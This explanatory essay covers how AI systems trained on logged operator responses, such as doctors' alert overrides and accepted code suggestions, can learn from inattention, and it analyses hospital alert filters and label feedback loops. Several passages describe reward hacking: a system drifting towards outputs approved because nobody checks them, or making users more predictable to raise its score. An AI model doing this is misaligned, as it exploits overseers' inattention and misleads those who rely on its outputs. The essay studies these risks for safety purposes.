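# Training AI on the responses of tired or hurried operators

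## How operators' responses become training signals, and where inattention enters

After release, many AI systems keep learning from what people do with their output. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug despite a warning from the hospital's software, a security analyst might close a case, a programmer might press Tab to accept a suggested line of code, or someone might scroll past a video. The software logs each event, and developers can train the next version on the log. Such data is plentiful and costs very little to collect.

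An operator is anyone whose responses to the system are logged, such as a doctor, an analyst, a programmer or an ordinary user. Some responses come from judgement and others from haste, habit or fatigue, and the log usually does not record which. A system trained on the log can become very good at predicting a "yes", or at getting one, without becoming good at being right. The damage depends less on how tired the operators are than on whether they are equally inattentive to everything the system shows them.

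### Accepting, dismissing and ignoring

Recommender-system researchers distinguish explicit feedback, such as a star rating, from implicit feedback, which is inferred from behaviour (accepting, dismissing, ignoring, clicking) rather than from a considered evaluation. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) attributes the popularity of implicit feedback to convenience, because rating items takes effort, while users produce clicks and purchases just by using the system.

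To train on such events, a developer has to turn them into numbers. In the simplest scheme, an accepted item is labeled 1 and a dismissed item 0, and the system learns to predict the label. The number can instead serve as a reward, the quantity that training is designed to increase.

Ignored items are hard to interpret. They usually far outnumber every other kind, and many methods count them as 0, the same as dismissals. Liang and colleagues object that the user may never have seen the item. A New Yorker who has not eaten at a Las Vegas restaurant has not rejected it, but the New York restaurants she passes over do reveal something about her taste, even though the log is blank in both cases.

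Blanks also become labels in medical data. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many models for predicting sepsis take their labels from laboratory tests, so a patient whom nobody tested is labeled as not having sepsis. Researchers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of patients who get tests.

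Operators can accept an item by pressing Tab, or dismiss it by closing a pop-up, without reading it. These actions look less ambiguous because the operator at least pressed something, but either can be a default response, meaning what an operator does with an item without examining it. *Bsmooth* (2016), a study of software that asks people which sense of a search term they mean, tried to measure how often workers leave a pre-selected answer in place out of indifference rather than satisfaction. Using explicit answers as a baseline, it estimated an average "laziness" rate of 5.1% over 62 terms, and 4.8% in a further run with a different default. The study concluded that these rates were low enough that implicit feedback should work nearly as well as explicit feedback. However, the spread around those averages was wide (13 and 8 percentage points), and that spread matters most for what follows.

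### Predicting the response or winning it

A developer can use the log in two ways. In imitation, the system learns to predict what the operator would do, and the product then filters or ranks items by that prediction. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out outputs, receives a reward for each and shifts towards those that earned more. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) contrasts cloning demonstrated behaviour with its own method, which fits a reward function to human feedback and then optimises that function. Fitting a reward function saves labour, because asking a person at every step of a training run would take far too much time. For most of the tasks, between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough. Any habit in that feedback can carry over into the reward function, which the training process then uses throughout the run.

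A system that imitates a tired doctor copies the doctor's oversights. If a system is instead rewarded whenever the operator approves its output, it can go further and drift towards outputs that get approved because nobody checks them. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the system's designers did not intend.

The line between the two is less sharp than it looks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender whose developers score it purely on how well it predicts clicks. Its score rises if it gets better at predicting or if its users become easier to predict. Only the first can happen in ordinary supervised training on a fixed data set, because the predictions cannot affect the data, but both can happen once the system is live and its predictions can influence users.

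Krueger and colleagues built a toy test in which the most accurate prediction for each of two random quantities was zero, but a wrong prediction for one made the other less variable from then on, and so easier to predict. Systems trained with plain gradient descent did not learn to make the wrong prediction. They often did when the researchers added an outer loop that trained several copies in parallel and replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further. These are small artificial environments, but a company runs roughly this kind of loop when it tries several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best metrics. Such a loop could favor versions that lead operators to always press the same button, because that makes their responses very easy to predict.

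### A model with three numbers

Take one type of item, say one kind of alert. Let t be the chance that an item of this type merits a positive response. Let a be the examination probability, the chance that the operator actually looks at the item before responding. Let d be the chance of a positive response when the operator does not look. An operator who dismisses every unread alert has d = 0, and one who accepts every unread suggestion has d = 1. If operators who do look always judge correctly, then

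P(positive) = a·t + (1 − a)·d

The first term represents judgement and the second represents habit. When d = 0, only a·t remains. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula for clicks, multiplying the chance that the user sees the item by the chance that the item is relevant. The click models of web search have the same form.

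The recorded rate is not enough to separate merit from attention, since a rate of 0.09 fits both t = 0.10 with a = 0.9 and t = 0.30 with a = 0.3. The slope of the formula with respect to a is t − d, so the response rate rises as attention falls whenever d exceeds t. Inattention therefore always lowers the rate for alerts that operators dismiss by default, and raises it for suggestions that they accept by default unless every suggestion is perfect.

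### Even inattention

If a and d are the same for every type of item, two types whose merit differs by t₁ − t₂ differ in recorded rate by a·(t₁ − t₂). The gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so ranking items by recorded rate still puts them in the right order, however tired the operators are, as long as they sometimes look at the items.

Machine learning theorists reached this result by studying label noise, which occurs when some labels in the training data are wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analysed noise whose rate depends only on the true label. Uniform inattention is noise of this kind. It turns a merited yes into a no with probability (1 − a)(1 − d), and a merited no into a yes with probability (1 − a)·d. They proved that the best classifiers for noisy and clean labels differ only in their thresholds. On a synthetic data set, their corrected methods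 stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies the result to astronomy, noting that an optimal scoring function can be learned directly from the noisy labels and that only the threshold is difficult to find.

Fatigue that affects all alert types equally therefore worsens calibration and increases the number of responses needed to tell the types apart. For example, if attention drops from a = 1 to a = 0.3 and operators dismiss the alerts they do not read, distinguishing an alert type with t = 0.10 from one with t = 0.12 takes about 3.6 times as many responses for the same confidence. If operators instead respond to unread alerts by coin flip (d = 0.5), it takes about 27 times as many.

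The calibration error can be serious. If the developer hides any alert type with a response rate below 0.05, both types disappear at a = 0.3, because their recorded rates are 0.030 and 0.036. They are still ranked correctly, but the cut-off is too high, since a recorded rate of 0.05 now corresponds to a rate of 0.167 on merit. Only one number needs correcting, though, and the same correction works for every type.

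Even if operators attend equally to every type of item at any given moment, the value of a can differ by type in the log. If operators become less attentive towards the end of a shift and one type of alert mostly fires then, that type has a lower a than the rest. Fatigue that affects all types equally is harmless to the ranking only if each type also arrives evenly over the shift.

### Uneven inattention: two worked examples

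The guarantee no longer holds once a varies with the item. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies noise whose rate depends on the item as well as the label. Its general formula for the noisy response rate reduces to the three-number model with the flip probabilities above. Such noise can change the order of items. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a flipped label is half the item's true chance of being positive. An item that is positive 95% of the time is then recorded as positive 52% of the time, while one that is positive 75% of the time is recorded as positive 56% of the time.

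The same thing happens with more familiar numbers.

| Item | Merit t | Examined a | Default d | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert type A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Alert type B | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Suggestion P | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion Q | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 |

If the two types of alert warn of equally serious harm, type B is more dangerous, because 120 of every 1,000 type B alerts are real, compared with 100 of every 1,000 type A alerts. Operators look at 900 of the type A alerts and act on 90, but they look at only 300 of the type B alerts and act on 36. A system that hides any type that operators act on less than 5% of the time would keep A and hide B. Operators would have had to examine about 42% of type B alerts for B to clear the cut-off, and more than 75% for it to rank above A.

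Hiding B also stops the system from getting new labels for B. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's output shapes the data it later trains on. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, because you can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. In the formal game of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner sees the true label when it predicts "positive" and records a blank symbol when it predicts "negative".

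Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of problems a learner can master in the easiest standard version of the game, with the label shown every time, can also be mastered under apple tasting without using randomness. But that result applies to algorithms designed for the purpose, not to a filter that simply drops whatever falls below a cut-off. The theory also assumes that tasting an apple reveals its true label, whereas an alert log records only what the operator did, and the operator may not have been looking.

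For suggestions, the error is in the opposite direction. With d = 1 the formula simplifies to 1 − a·(1 − t), so a suggestion fails only if the operator looks at it and finds it bad. P is wrong half the time but gets 0.90 because hardly anyone checks it. That is higher than the 0.82 for Q, which is right four times out of five but is checked by nearly everyone.

That expression multiplies attention by error, so halving either the error rate or the operators' attention, starting from Q, raises acceptance from 0.82 to 0.91. A training process that uses only the acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two changes, and it rewards less attention as much as fewer errors. This is the concern about using the acceptance rate as a reward for coding tools.

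### Why a good proxy can still fail

Training a tool to maximise acceptance can lower the quality of its suggestions, even when people accept good suggestions more often than bad ones. Suppose the tool in this example shows P and Q equally often, and people accept every suggestion that merits it and some that don't. Average merit is 0.65 and average acceptance is 0.86, so the correlation between acceptance and merit across the suggestions shown is about 0.55. If the tool is then trained to maximise acceptance, it shows only P. Acceptance rises to 0.90 and merit drops to 0.50.

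This fits the definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy serves the true goal less well than the base policy did. They found this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in the training of a language model on human feedback. In each case the correlation held under the base policy but broke down under optimisation. They propose penalising the trained system for straying from the base policy, with a stronger penalty needed when the correlation is weaker.

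Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard, under which increasing the proxy reward must never lower the true reward. They proved that if the system may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, this is possible only when one of the two rewards is constant. Operator acceptance therefore fails that standard, as does any other practical reward.

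Accepted suggestions feed a loop of their own, because an unread acceptance hands the system its own output back as a label. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, model a data set that grows each round by m fresh human labels and k labels from the current model. If each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, the total stays below δ·(m + k)/m, however long the loop runs. Apply this to operators who examine a fifth of the suggestions and wave the rest through, and the ceiling is five times δ; as attention approaches zero, the ceiling disappears. (The theorem takes the human labels to be a fair sample. Labels from operators who examine some kinds of item and skip others are not.)

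Measuring accuracy on the log does not reveal this. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, associate a self-reinforcing loop with heavy use of a system's predictions and close adherence to them. In their model, the sign of such a loop is that the gap between predictions and recorded data shrinks towards zero, so the system appears increasingly accurate on data it helped produce.

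### When the order survives, and what the log cannot settle

Uneven attention can leave a ranking intact. Menon and colleagues give conditions under which the order survives noise that varies with the item. In the three-number model, these conditions mean that with d = 0 the ranking holds if operators look at least as often at the types that more often merit action, and with d = 1 it holds if they look at least as hard at the worse suggestions. In both cases, attention goes where the default response would most often be wrong. An operator with good instincts about what to check may do this, but whether real operators do is an empirical question.

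Menon and colleagues show that some label noise doesn't move the line between items more likely to be a yes and items more likely to be a no. The noise must be equally likely to flip a yes and a no, and must flip each item's label less than half the time, but the flip rate can vary from item to item. In the model this requires d = 0.5. The result gives little help with operators, because hardly any default response is a coin flip and alert filters rarely put their cut-off at one half.

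A bigger log doesn't solve the problem either. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that with noise of this general kind, the worst-case error cannot fall below a level proportional to the average noise rate. Getting below that level requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

The model makes a strong assumption. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) points out that multiplying exposure by relevance presumes that, among items with the same recorded features, the ones people see are no more relevant than the ones they miss, and it describes this as rarely true in practice. Suppose the operator who opens only 300 of the 1,000 type B alerts chooses them by glancing at the patient's name and the drug. If those glances pick out all 120 real alerts, the operator misses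 none by skipping the other 700, and the recorded rate is 0.12 rather than 0.036, which assumes that the operator skips alerts blindly.

Low attention has many causes besides fatigue. Alert fatigue, in which people become less responsive after receiving many alerts, especially uninformative ones, is a plausible cause in hospitals and security centres. An operator may also skip an item because the screen hides it, because a colleague is already handling it, or because checking takes longer than the item is worth. Where the neglected step is a medical test, Chang and colleagues list clinicians' biases and unequal access to care among the causes, and they note that undertesting misses no one if the untested patients do not have the condition. The letter *a* covers all of these causes, so evidence that a model has learned a shortcut from operators' responses does not by itself show that tiredness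 caused the shortcut.

A dismissal is often correct. Even for type B in the blind case, where the operator ignores 70% of the alerts, 880 of the 964 dismissals are correct, and the 84 incorrect ones look the same in the log.

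## Hospital medication alerts and models trained on doctors' overrides

When a doctor enters a prescription in a hospital's ordering system, software checks it against the patient's record and warns of possible problems, such as a known allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for weak kidneys. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules in a drug database. The doctor can usually override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. Doctors have complained for years that most of the alerts are useless, and hospitals log every response, so some researchers have trained models on these logs to identify alerts to drop.

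### What an override records

Doctors override most alerts, and they are often right to. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians checked patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert: 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, 14.3% to 57% for alerts about prescribing to elderly patients, and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor", but Poly and colleagues note that nobody confirmed they had.

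Five of the studies also looked at harm, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. In one, set in intensive care, Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

The review's most useful figures for anyone planning to train on overrides come from a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues. The last column of the table below combines the study's override rates with the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

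| Alert type | Alerts accepted | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 71.4% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 39.8% | 12% | 53 |
| Drug allergy | 22.6% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 22.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 21.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Preferred substitute drug | 15.0% | 57% | 37 |

Doctors accepted allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were sound, while nearly all the kidney overrides were mistakes. A model that learned only how often doctors accept each type of alert would treat the two alike.

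The log can also be wrong about what the doctor did. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied an emergency department in Seoul where alerts appear as a line of text beside the order and need no click. They picked 20 alerts that doctors often overrode and drew 382 cases. The log recorded 200 of these as overridden and 182 as not. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the charts and found that only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant to the patient. The doctors responded appropriately to 353 alerts (92.4%), mostly by ignoring ones that didn't apply, but to only 13 of the 28 relevant ones.

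The 7.3% is not an estimate for hospital alerts in general, because the researchers deliberately chose alerts that doctors tend to ignore and left out drug interactions. The reviewers also disagreed a fair amount. Their agreement on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the response was appropriate.

The more important comparison for training is between the alerts logged as overridden, of which 7% were relevant, and those logged as heeded, of which 7.7% were. Many doctors had cancelled the order when the alert appeared and then re-entered it within 48 hours, which the log counted as heeding the alert. Once Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, the override rate in the sample was 92.9%. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that looked heeded had therefore ended in an override. Each group had only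 14 relevant alerts, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. Still, a model trained on the log's labels would have learned very little about relevance.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that doctors at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in one year. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts for allergies with a potentially life-threatening reaction on record. The software asks for a reason, but physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

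Most of these alerts may well have been useless, even though the overrides look like pure habit. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy went into the record. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts on those grounds. They concede that their doctors may override nearly everything, in which case the overrides are no evidence that the alerts were useless. The record of earlier doses is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone read the alert.

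### Is it fatigue?

People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two ideas. One is overload, where clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort. The other is desensitisation, where they gradually stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to test the two separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used three and a half years of data on 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts.

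The findings gave some support to the idea that overload makes clinicians accept fewer reminders. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. However, the number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no difference.

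There was no support for desensitisation. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, and only one had a high acceptance rate that later fell. It was a flu-vaccine reminder, and the rate may have fallen because many patients have already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

These results are weaker evidence for or against an effect of tiredness than they might look. The 30% figure compares averages across clinicians, not the same clinician on quiet and busy days. Clinicians who get many reminders per visit may have more complicated patients, and the analysis could adjust for other illnesses only by using an average for each clinician. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect some unmeasured difference between patients. The study found no effect of annual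 workload, but the number of visits per year is a poor measure of how tired a doctor is at the end of a long shift, and the records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions.

Other research is mixed too. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial by Embi and Leonard in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

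Responses to repeated drug alerts are the clearest sign of habit in the New York data. When clinicians had overridden the first alert, they overrode later ones for the same patient 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first. But clinicians would also repeat a good decision. If a patient has been taking two drugs together for a year without trouble, the doctor has little reason to reconsider at each renewal.

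So the word "fatigue" implies a cause that no one has measured. For training, the cause matters less than the pattern. Clinicians respond less when alerts are numerous and repetitive, and some types of alert repeat far more than others. That would make attention uneven across types, and ranking alerts by response rate can go wrong when attention is uneven.

### Predicting the doctor's response

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, built a model of this kind at a university teaching hospital in Taiwan. The hospital's software, which compares each prescribed drug with the patient's diagnosis, had raised alerts on about 3% of prescriptions over ten months. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 6,453 prescriptions, each with a record of whether the doctor accepted or rejected the alert. The model's inputs were the patient's age and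 sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the identity of the physician, with a separate column for each of 227 physicians.

The researchers trained five kinds of model on part of the data and tested them on a randomly chosen fifth. The best, a neural network, reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) of 0.94. This means that it scores a randomly chosen accepted alert higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 94% of the time. The researchers propose using these predictions to filter alerts. If the model predicts that the doctor will accept an alert, it would appear as usual. If the model predicts a rejection, the software would show either nothing or a softer notice that doesn't interrupt. The system would still record every alert and would email each physician a weekly report.

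The model's score of 0.94 contains no information about safety. The log, the model and its score would be the same whether every rejected alert was a false alarm or every one was a real danger that the doctor missed. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check the patients' charts or outcomes.

Including the physician's identity makes this worse. Some doctors reject nearly every alert, and a model can score well by learning who they are. The filter would then stop warning them. That is sensible if a doctor rejects alerts because she is a specialist who knows more about the drugs than the database contains, but if she rejects them because she is always in a hurry, the filter removes warnings from the doctor who most needs them. The model can't distinguish these cases. Poly and colleagues say they had to leave out physicians' experience and working periods, among other factors, because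 the records don't include them.

Showing a doctor an alert they will override anyway does no good, and hiding it saves a few seconds and some irritation. This is a reasonable argument for such a filter, but it holds only if the doctor's response is fixed. The label records what a doctor did with an alert that arrived among many others, which the filter is meant to remove. A doctor who dismisses a kidney warning in a stream of trivial ones might read it if it came alone. A little evidence supports this. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Some of that fall is arithmetic, because removing the alerts that people override most lowers the average even if nobody's behaviour changes.

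Alerts that doctors wrongly ignore can also be made harder to dismiss. In their review, published four months before the model, Poly and colleagues recommended "hard stops", which doctors cannot simply click past, for drug-interaction, kidney and geriatric alerts, because doctors so often override these wrongly. A filter trained on doctors' responses would tend to hide these alerts instead, because it hides the ones that doctors often override.

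A much larger study has the same gap. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a review, describes a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues at a US university medical centre, with 3,481,634 alerts and 8,270 providers. Liu's team set their models to keep at least 99% of the alerts that had led to a successful response. The best model could then filter out 54% of all alerts, and 19% of those remaining were successful.

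If 19% of the remaining 46% were successful, then roughly 9% of all alerts were, or about 300,000 in the year. By losing 1% of those, the filter would hide about 3,000 alerts a year that providers would have acted on. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for removing nearly 1.9 million interruptions. But the 99% figure covers only alerts that providers did act on, so it doesn't show how many of the 1.9 million were warnings they should have acted on and didn't.

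No one seems to have put a filter trained on users' responses into routine use by the time of the 2024 review by Graafsma and colleagues. They searched the literature up to May 2023 and found ten studies that used AI to improve hospital medication alerts. Only two of the ten systems were in use, and both tried to detect prescribing errors. The two that predicted users' responses, Liu's and the Taiwanese one, were not in use. None of the ten studies had tested its model on outside data. The case against response-trained filters therefore rests on how they work rather than on recorded harm to patients.

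In one of the ten studies, Corny and colleagues tested a system in a French hospital on a different target, identifying prescribing errors. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the existing software. That is well below 0.94, but it is more useful for judging safety because it measures how well the system identifies prescriptions that were wrong.

### Flagging unusual prescriptions instead

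A model can also avoid learning from dismissals by learning from the prescriptions themselves. MedAware, a commercial system, looks for prescriptions that are statistically unusual for that kind of patient. It does not need data on how anyone responded to earlier alerts, so it does not learn that alerts are useless when a doctor closes them all unread.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, as Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues describe in *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026). The main evidence comes from a study there by Segal and colleagues. The system first ran silently for several months, and then an internal medicine department began to see its alerts. MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the hospital's older rule-based software. 85% of MedAware's alerts were clinically relevant, compared with 16% of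 the older software's, and 43% led to a change in practice, compared with 5.3%.

Bonesteel and colleagues, one of whom works at Sheba, report this as more than eight times as many prescribing changes, which is true per alert but not in total. For every 1,000 prescriptions, the old software produced 371 alerts, of which about 59 were relevant and about 20 led to a prescribing change. MedAware produced four alerts, of which about three were relevant and about two led to a change. MedAware is far less annoying, but it doesn't catch all the same problems, and Sheba ran it alongside the old rules rather than in place of them. It also catches problems that the rules miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of the alerts clinically valid.

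Outlier detection can miss a mistake that most doctors make, because that mistake is not unusual. It can also miss unusual orders and flag ordinary ones. At a Canadian mother-and-child hospital, Hogue and colleagues used a different method to find atypical drug orders. It caught only 26% of them, and only 35% of its flags were correct.

MedGuard, a more recent system, puts suggested diagnoses into the alerts themselves. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested it in outpatient care in Taiwan (*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, 2025). They are a different team from the one behind the American filter, and at least one of them works for AESOP Technology, a company in Taipei. If accepting a suggestion is the quickest way to get past an alert, some acceptances will be automatic, so even a high acceptance rate would not prove that the alerts were useful. The study had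 no comparison group that could help to separate these from considered acceptances.

### When trust in a model changes the outcome

Clinicians' behaviour can still affect a model's training data when the model learns from an outcome, such as whether the patient died, instead of from what doctors click. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctors believe it, they may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The record now shows a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

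Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 stays in intensive care at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. No real patient's care changed. For each new batch of patients, the simulation went as follows:

1. The current model predicts death or survival for each patient.
2. For each patient, the simulation flips a weighted coin that comes up heads with probability γ, the clinicians' level of trust.
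3. If the model predicted death, the patient really survived and the coin came up heads, the simulation changes the label to death. Otherwise it keeps the true label.
4. The model trains on the resulting labels.
5. The researchers reset the cut-off for predicting death so that the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly expects to die, appears to stay at its target.

Only false predictions of death can alter a label here. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient gets treatment and dies anyway, so the label stays correct.

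The last step explains how the error can grow while everything looks normal. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 will die and 900 would survive with treatment, and the target false positive rate is 20%. The model wrongly flags 180 of the 900. With full trust (γ = 1), all 180 go into the data as deaths. That leaves 720 recorded survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so its false positive rate appears to be zero. To get back to 20%, the cut-off has to drop until the model flags 144 of the 720. It now flags 324 of the 900 patients who would have survived, so its actual false positive rate is 36%. Another round takes it to 49%. This simplified example uses only the newest batch to set the cut-off and leaves the model itself unchanged. The actual simulation set the cut-off on the old and new data together, which slows the climb. Leaving the cut-off where it was made the effect stronger.

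When Adam and colleagues ran the simulation with logistic regression, a simple linear model, the false positive rate on untouched test data kept rising over 50 updates while the AUC stayed flat. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, and that order barely changed. The line between predicted death and predicted survival moved, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed the rise in false positives.

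More flexible models did worse. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the corrupted labels damaged the ranking too. Without the feedback loop, a random forest updated every year did much better than one trained only on data up to 1997, but with the loop it did worse.

How the hospital updates its model also matters. The most vulnerable scheme made a single small adjustment using only the newest batch of data. Retraining each year on only the past year's data was also among the worst, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new records system. The false positive rate rose least when the training data still included the original data from before the model went into use, because those clean labels limit how closely the model fits the corrupted ones.

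### Trust, and discarding suspect records

Lower trust slowed the damage considerably. Adam and colleagues tried fixed levels of trust (γ) from 0.5 to 1, and a version in which trust falls as the model gets worse, with γ equal to one minus the model's latest false positive rate. The second version worked for XGBoost, which also combines decision trees, but failed for random forests. The random forest's cut-off rose quickly as it was adjusted to hold the model's target on the accumulated data. This lowered the model's false positive rate on the original data, so the simulated clinicians trust it more. Even this version gives clinicians better information than they would have in practice, because it lets them judge the model on clean labels. Doctors on a real ward would see that most of the patients it flagged had died, and might reasonably conclude that it was very good.

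γ represents deference. The researchers connect it with automation complacency, in which clinicians rely on a system more than they should because it has been right before. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer over one's own judgement. Nobody in the simulation gets tired or hurried, and the researchers chose the value of γ rather than measuring it. An exhausted doctor would plausibly defer more, which would mean a higher γ, but the study has no evidence on that.

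The chance of deferring to the model is the same for every patient, but deferring causes labeling errors only for patients the model has already misjudged. Each of these errors therefore confirms an existing mistake.

To repair the data, the researchers tried discarding records that might be corrupted. They compared three methods with an ideal one that removes exactly the false labels, which is possible only in a simulation:

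- Dropping every new patient whom the model had predicted would die worked best and came closest to the ideal.
- Dropping patients recorded as dead at random, in numbers that matched the unexpected rise in deaths, did nearly as well.
- Dropping the patients whom the model had flagged with the least confidence did worse than dropping at random.

The third result is surprising, because a patient who barely crossed the cut-off seems the most likely to be a mistake. The method assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and that patients do not change over the years, and at least one of those assumptions was evidently wrong. There is also reason to be cautious about the first result, because dropping everyone predicted to die improved the AUC on this data even without a feedback loop. The method's success therefore doesn't come entirely from removing false labels.

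Adam's team also proposed detecting the loop by checking whether the model suddenly seems to predict a larger share of the deaths after it goes into use. Such an improvement may mean that its predictions have begun to produce the outcomes.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same team, added data on incomes and credit risk to the hospital records. Here p is the chance that a wrong prediction becomes the recorded label. Most of the experiments used the worst case, p = 1, where the model in effect makes every decision by itself. Engineers often choose the cut-off for a positive prediction that maximises F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. On the hospital data this gave a false positive rate of 19%. A cut-off with a rate of 9% had a slightly lower F1 at first but did better in the long run. Simpler models also held up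 better than complex ones when the error rate was high, because complex models fit false labels more closely.

To test the effect of human checking, the researchers compared two models that at first put about the same number of false labels into the data. One had a 20% false positive rate, but half of its errors were corrected before they reached the labels (p = 0.5). The other had a 10% rate, and all of its errors reached the labels. The first deteriorated considerably less. Raising the cut-off removes only borderline errors, whereas the simulated corrections fell at random and so also caught errors that the model was confident about. A doctor who overrules the model on a random half of its mistakes could therefore do more good than a stricter cut-off. But real doctors probably don't choose at random, and may be most likely to go along with the model when its confidence is highest.

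Adam and colleagues also point out that a silent trial, the usual safety check before deployment, cannot detect any of this. The model runs on real patients during the trial, but its predictions stay hidden, so nobody acts on them and they cannot affect the labels.

Successful predictions can corrupt labels as well. If a model correctly warns that a patient is deteriorating and the staff prevent it, the record shows a high-risk patient who turned out fine. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that updating a risk score that already guides treatment can leave it miscalibrated. A model retrained on such records may rate similar patients as low-risk, and they might then lose the care that kept the earlier patients safe.

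The size of the effect depends on how often clinicians follow a model and how often that changes the patient's outcome. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports real figures for CHARTwatch, a system that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act when they agreed. The researchers then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. The simulation closest to what they had observed assumed that an alert saves about 10% of the patients who would otherwise have died. They concluded that contaminated labels would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any single retraining, but that the losses would add up over time.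 In some of the simulations, the problem was smaller when they left out patients who had triggered an alert and then not deteriorated.

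## Security alerts: a system that learns from analysts' decisions

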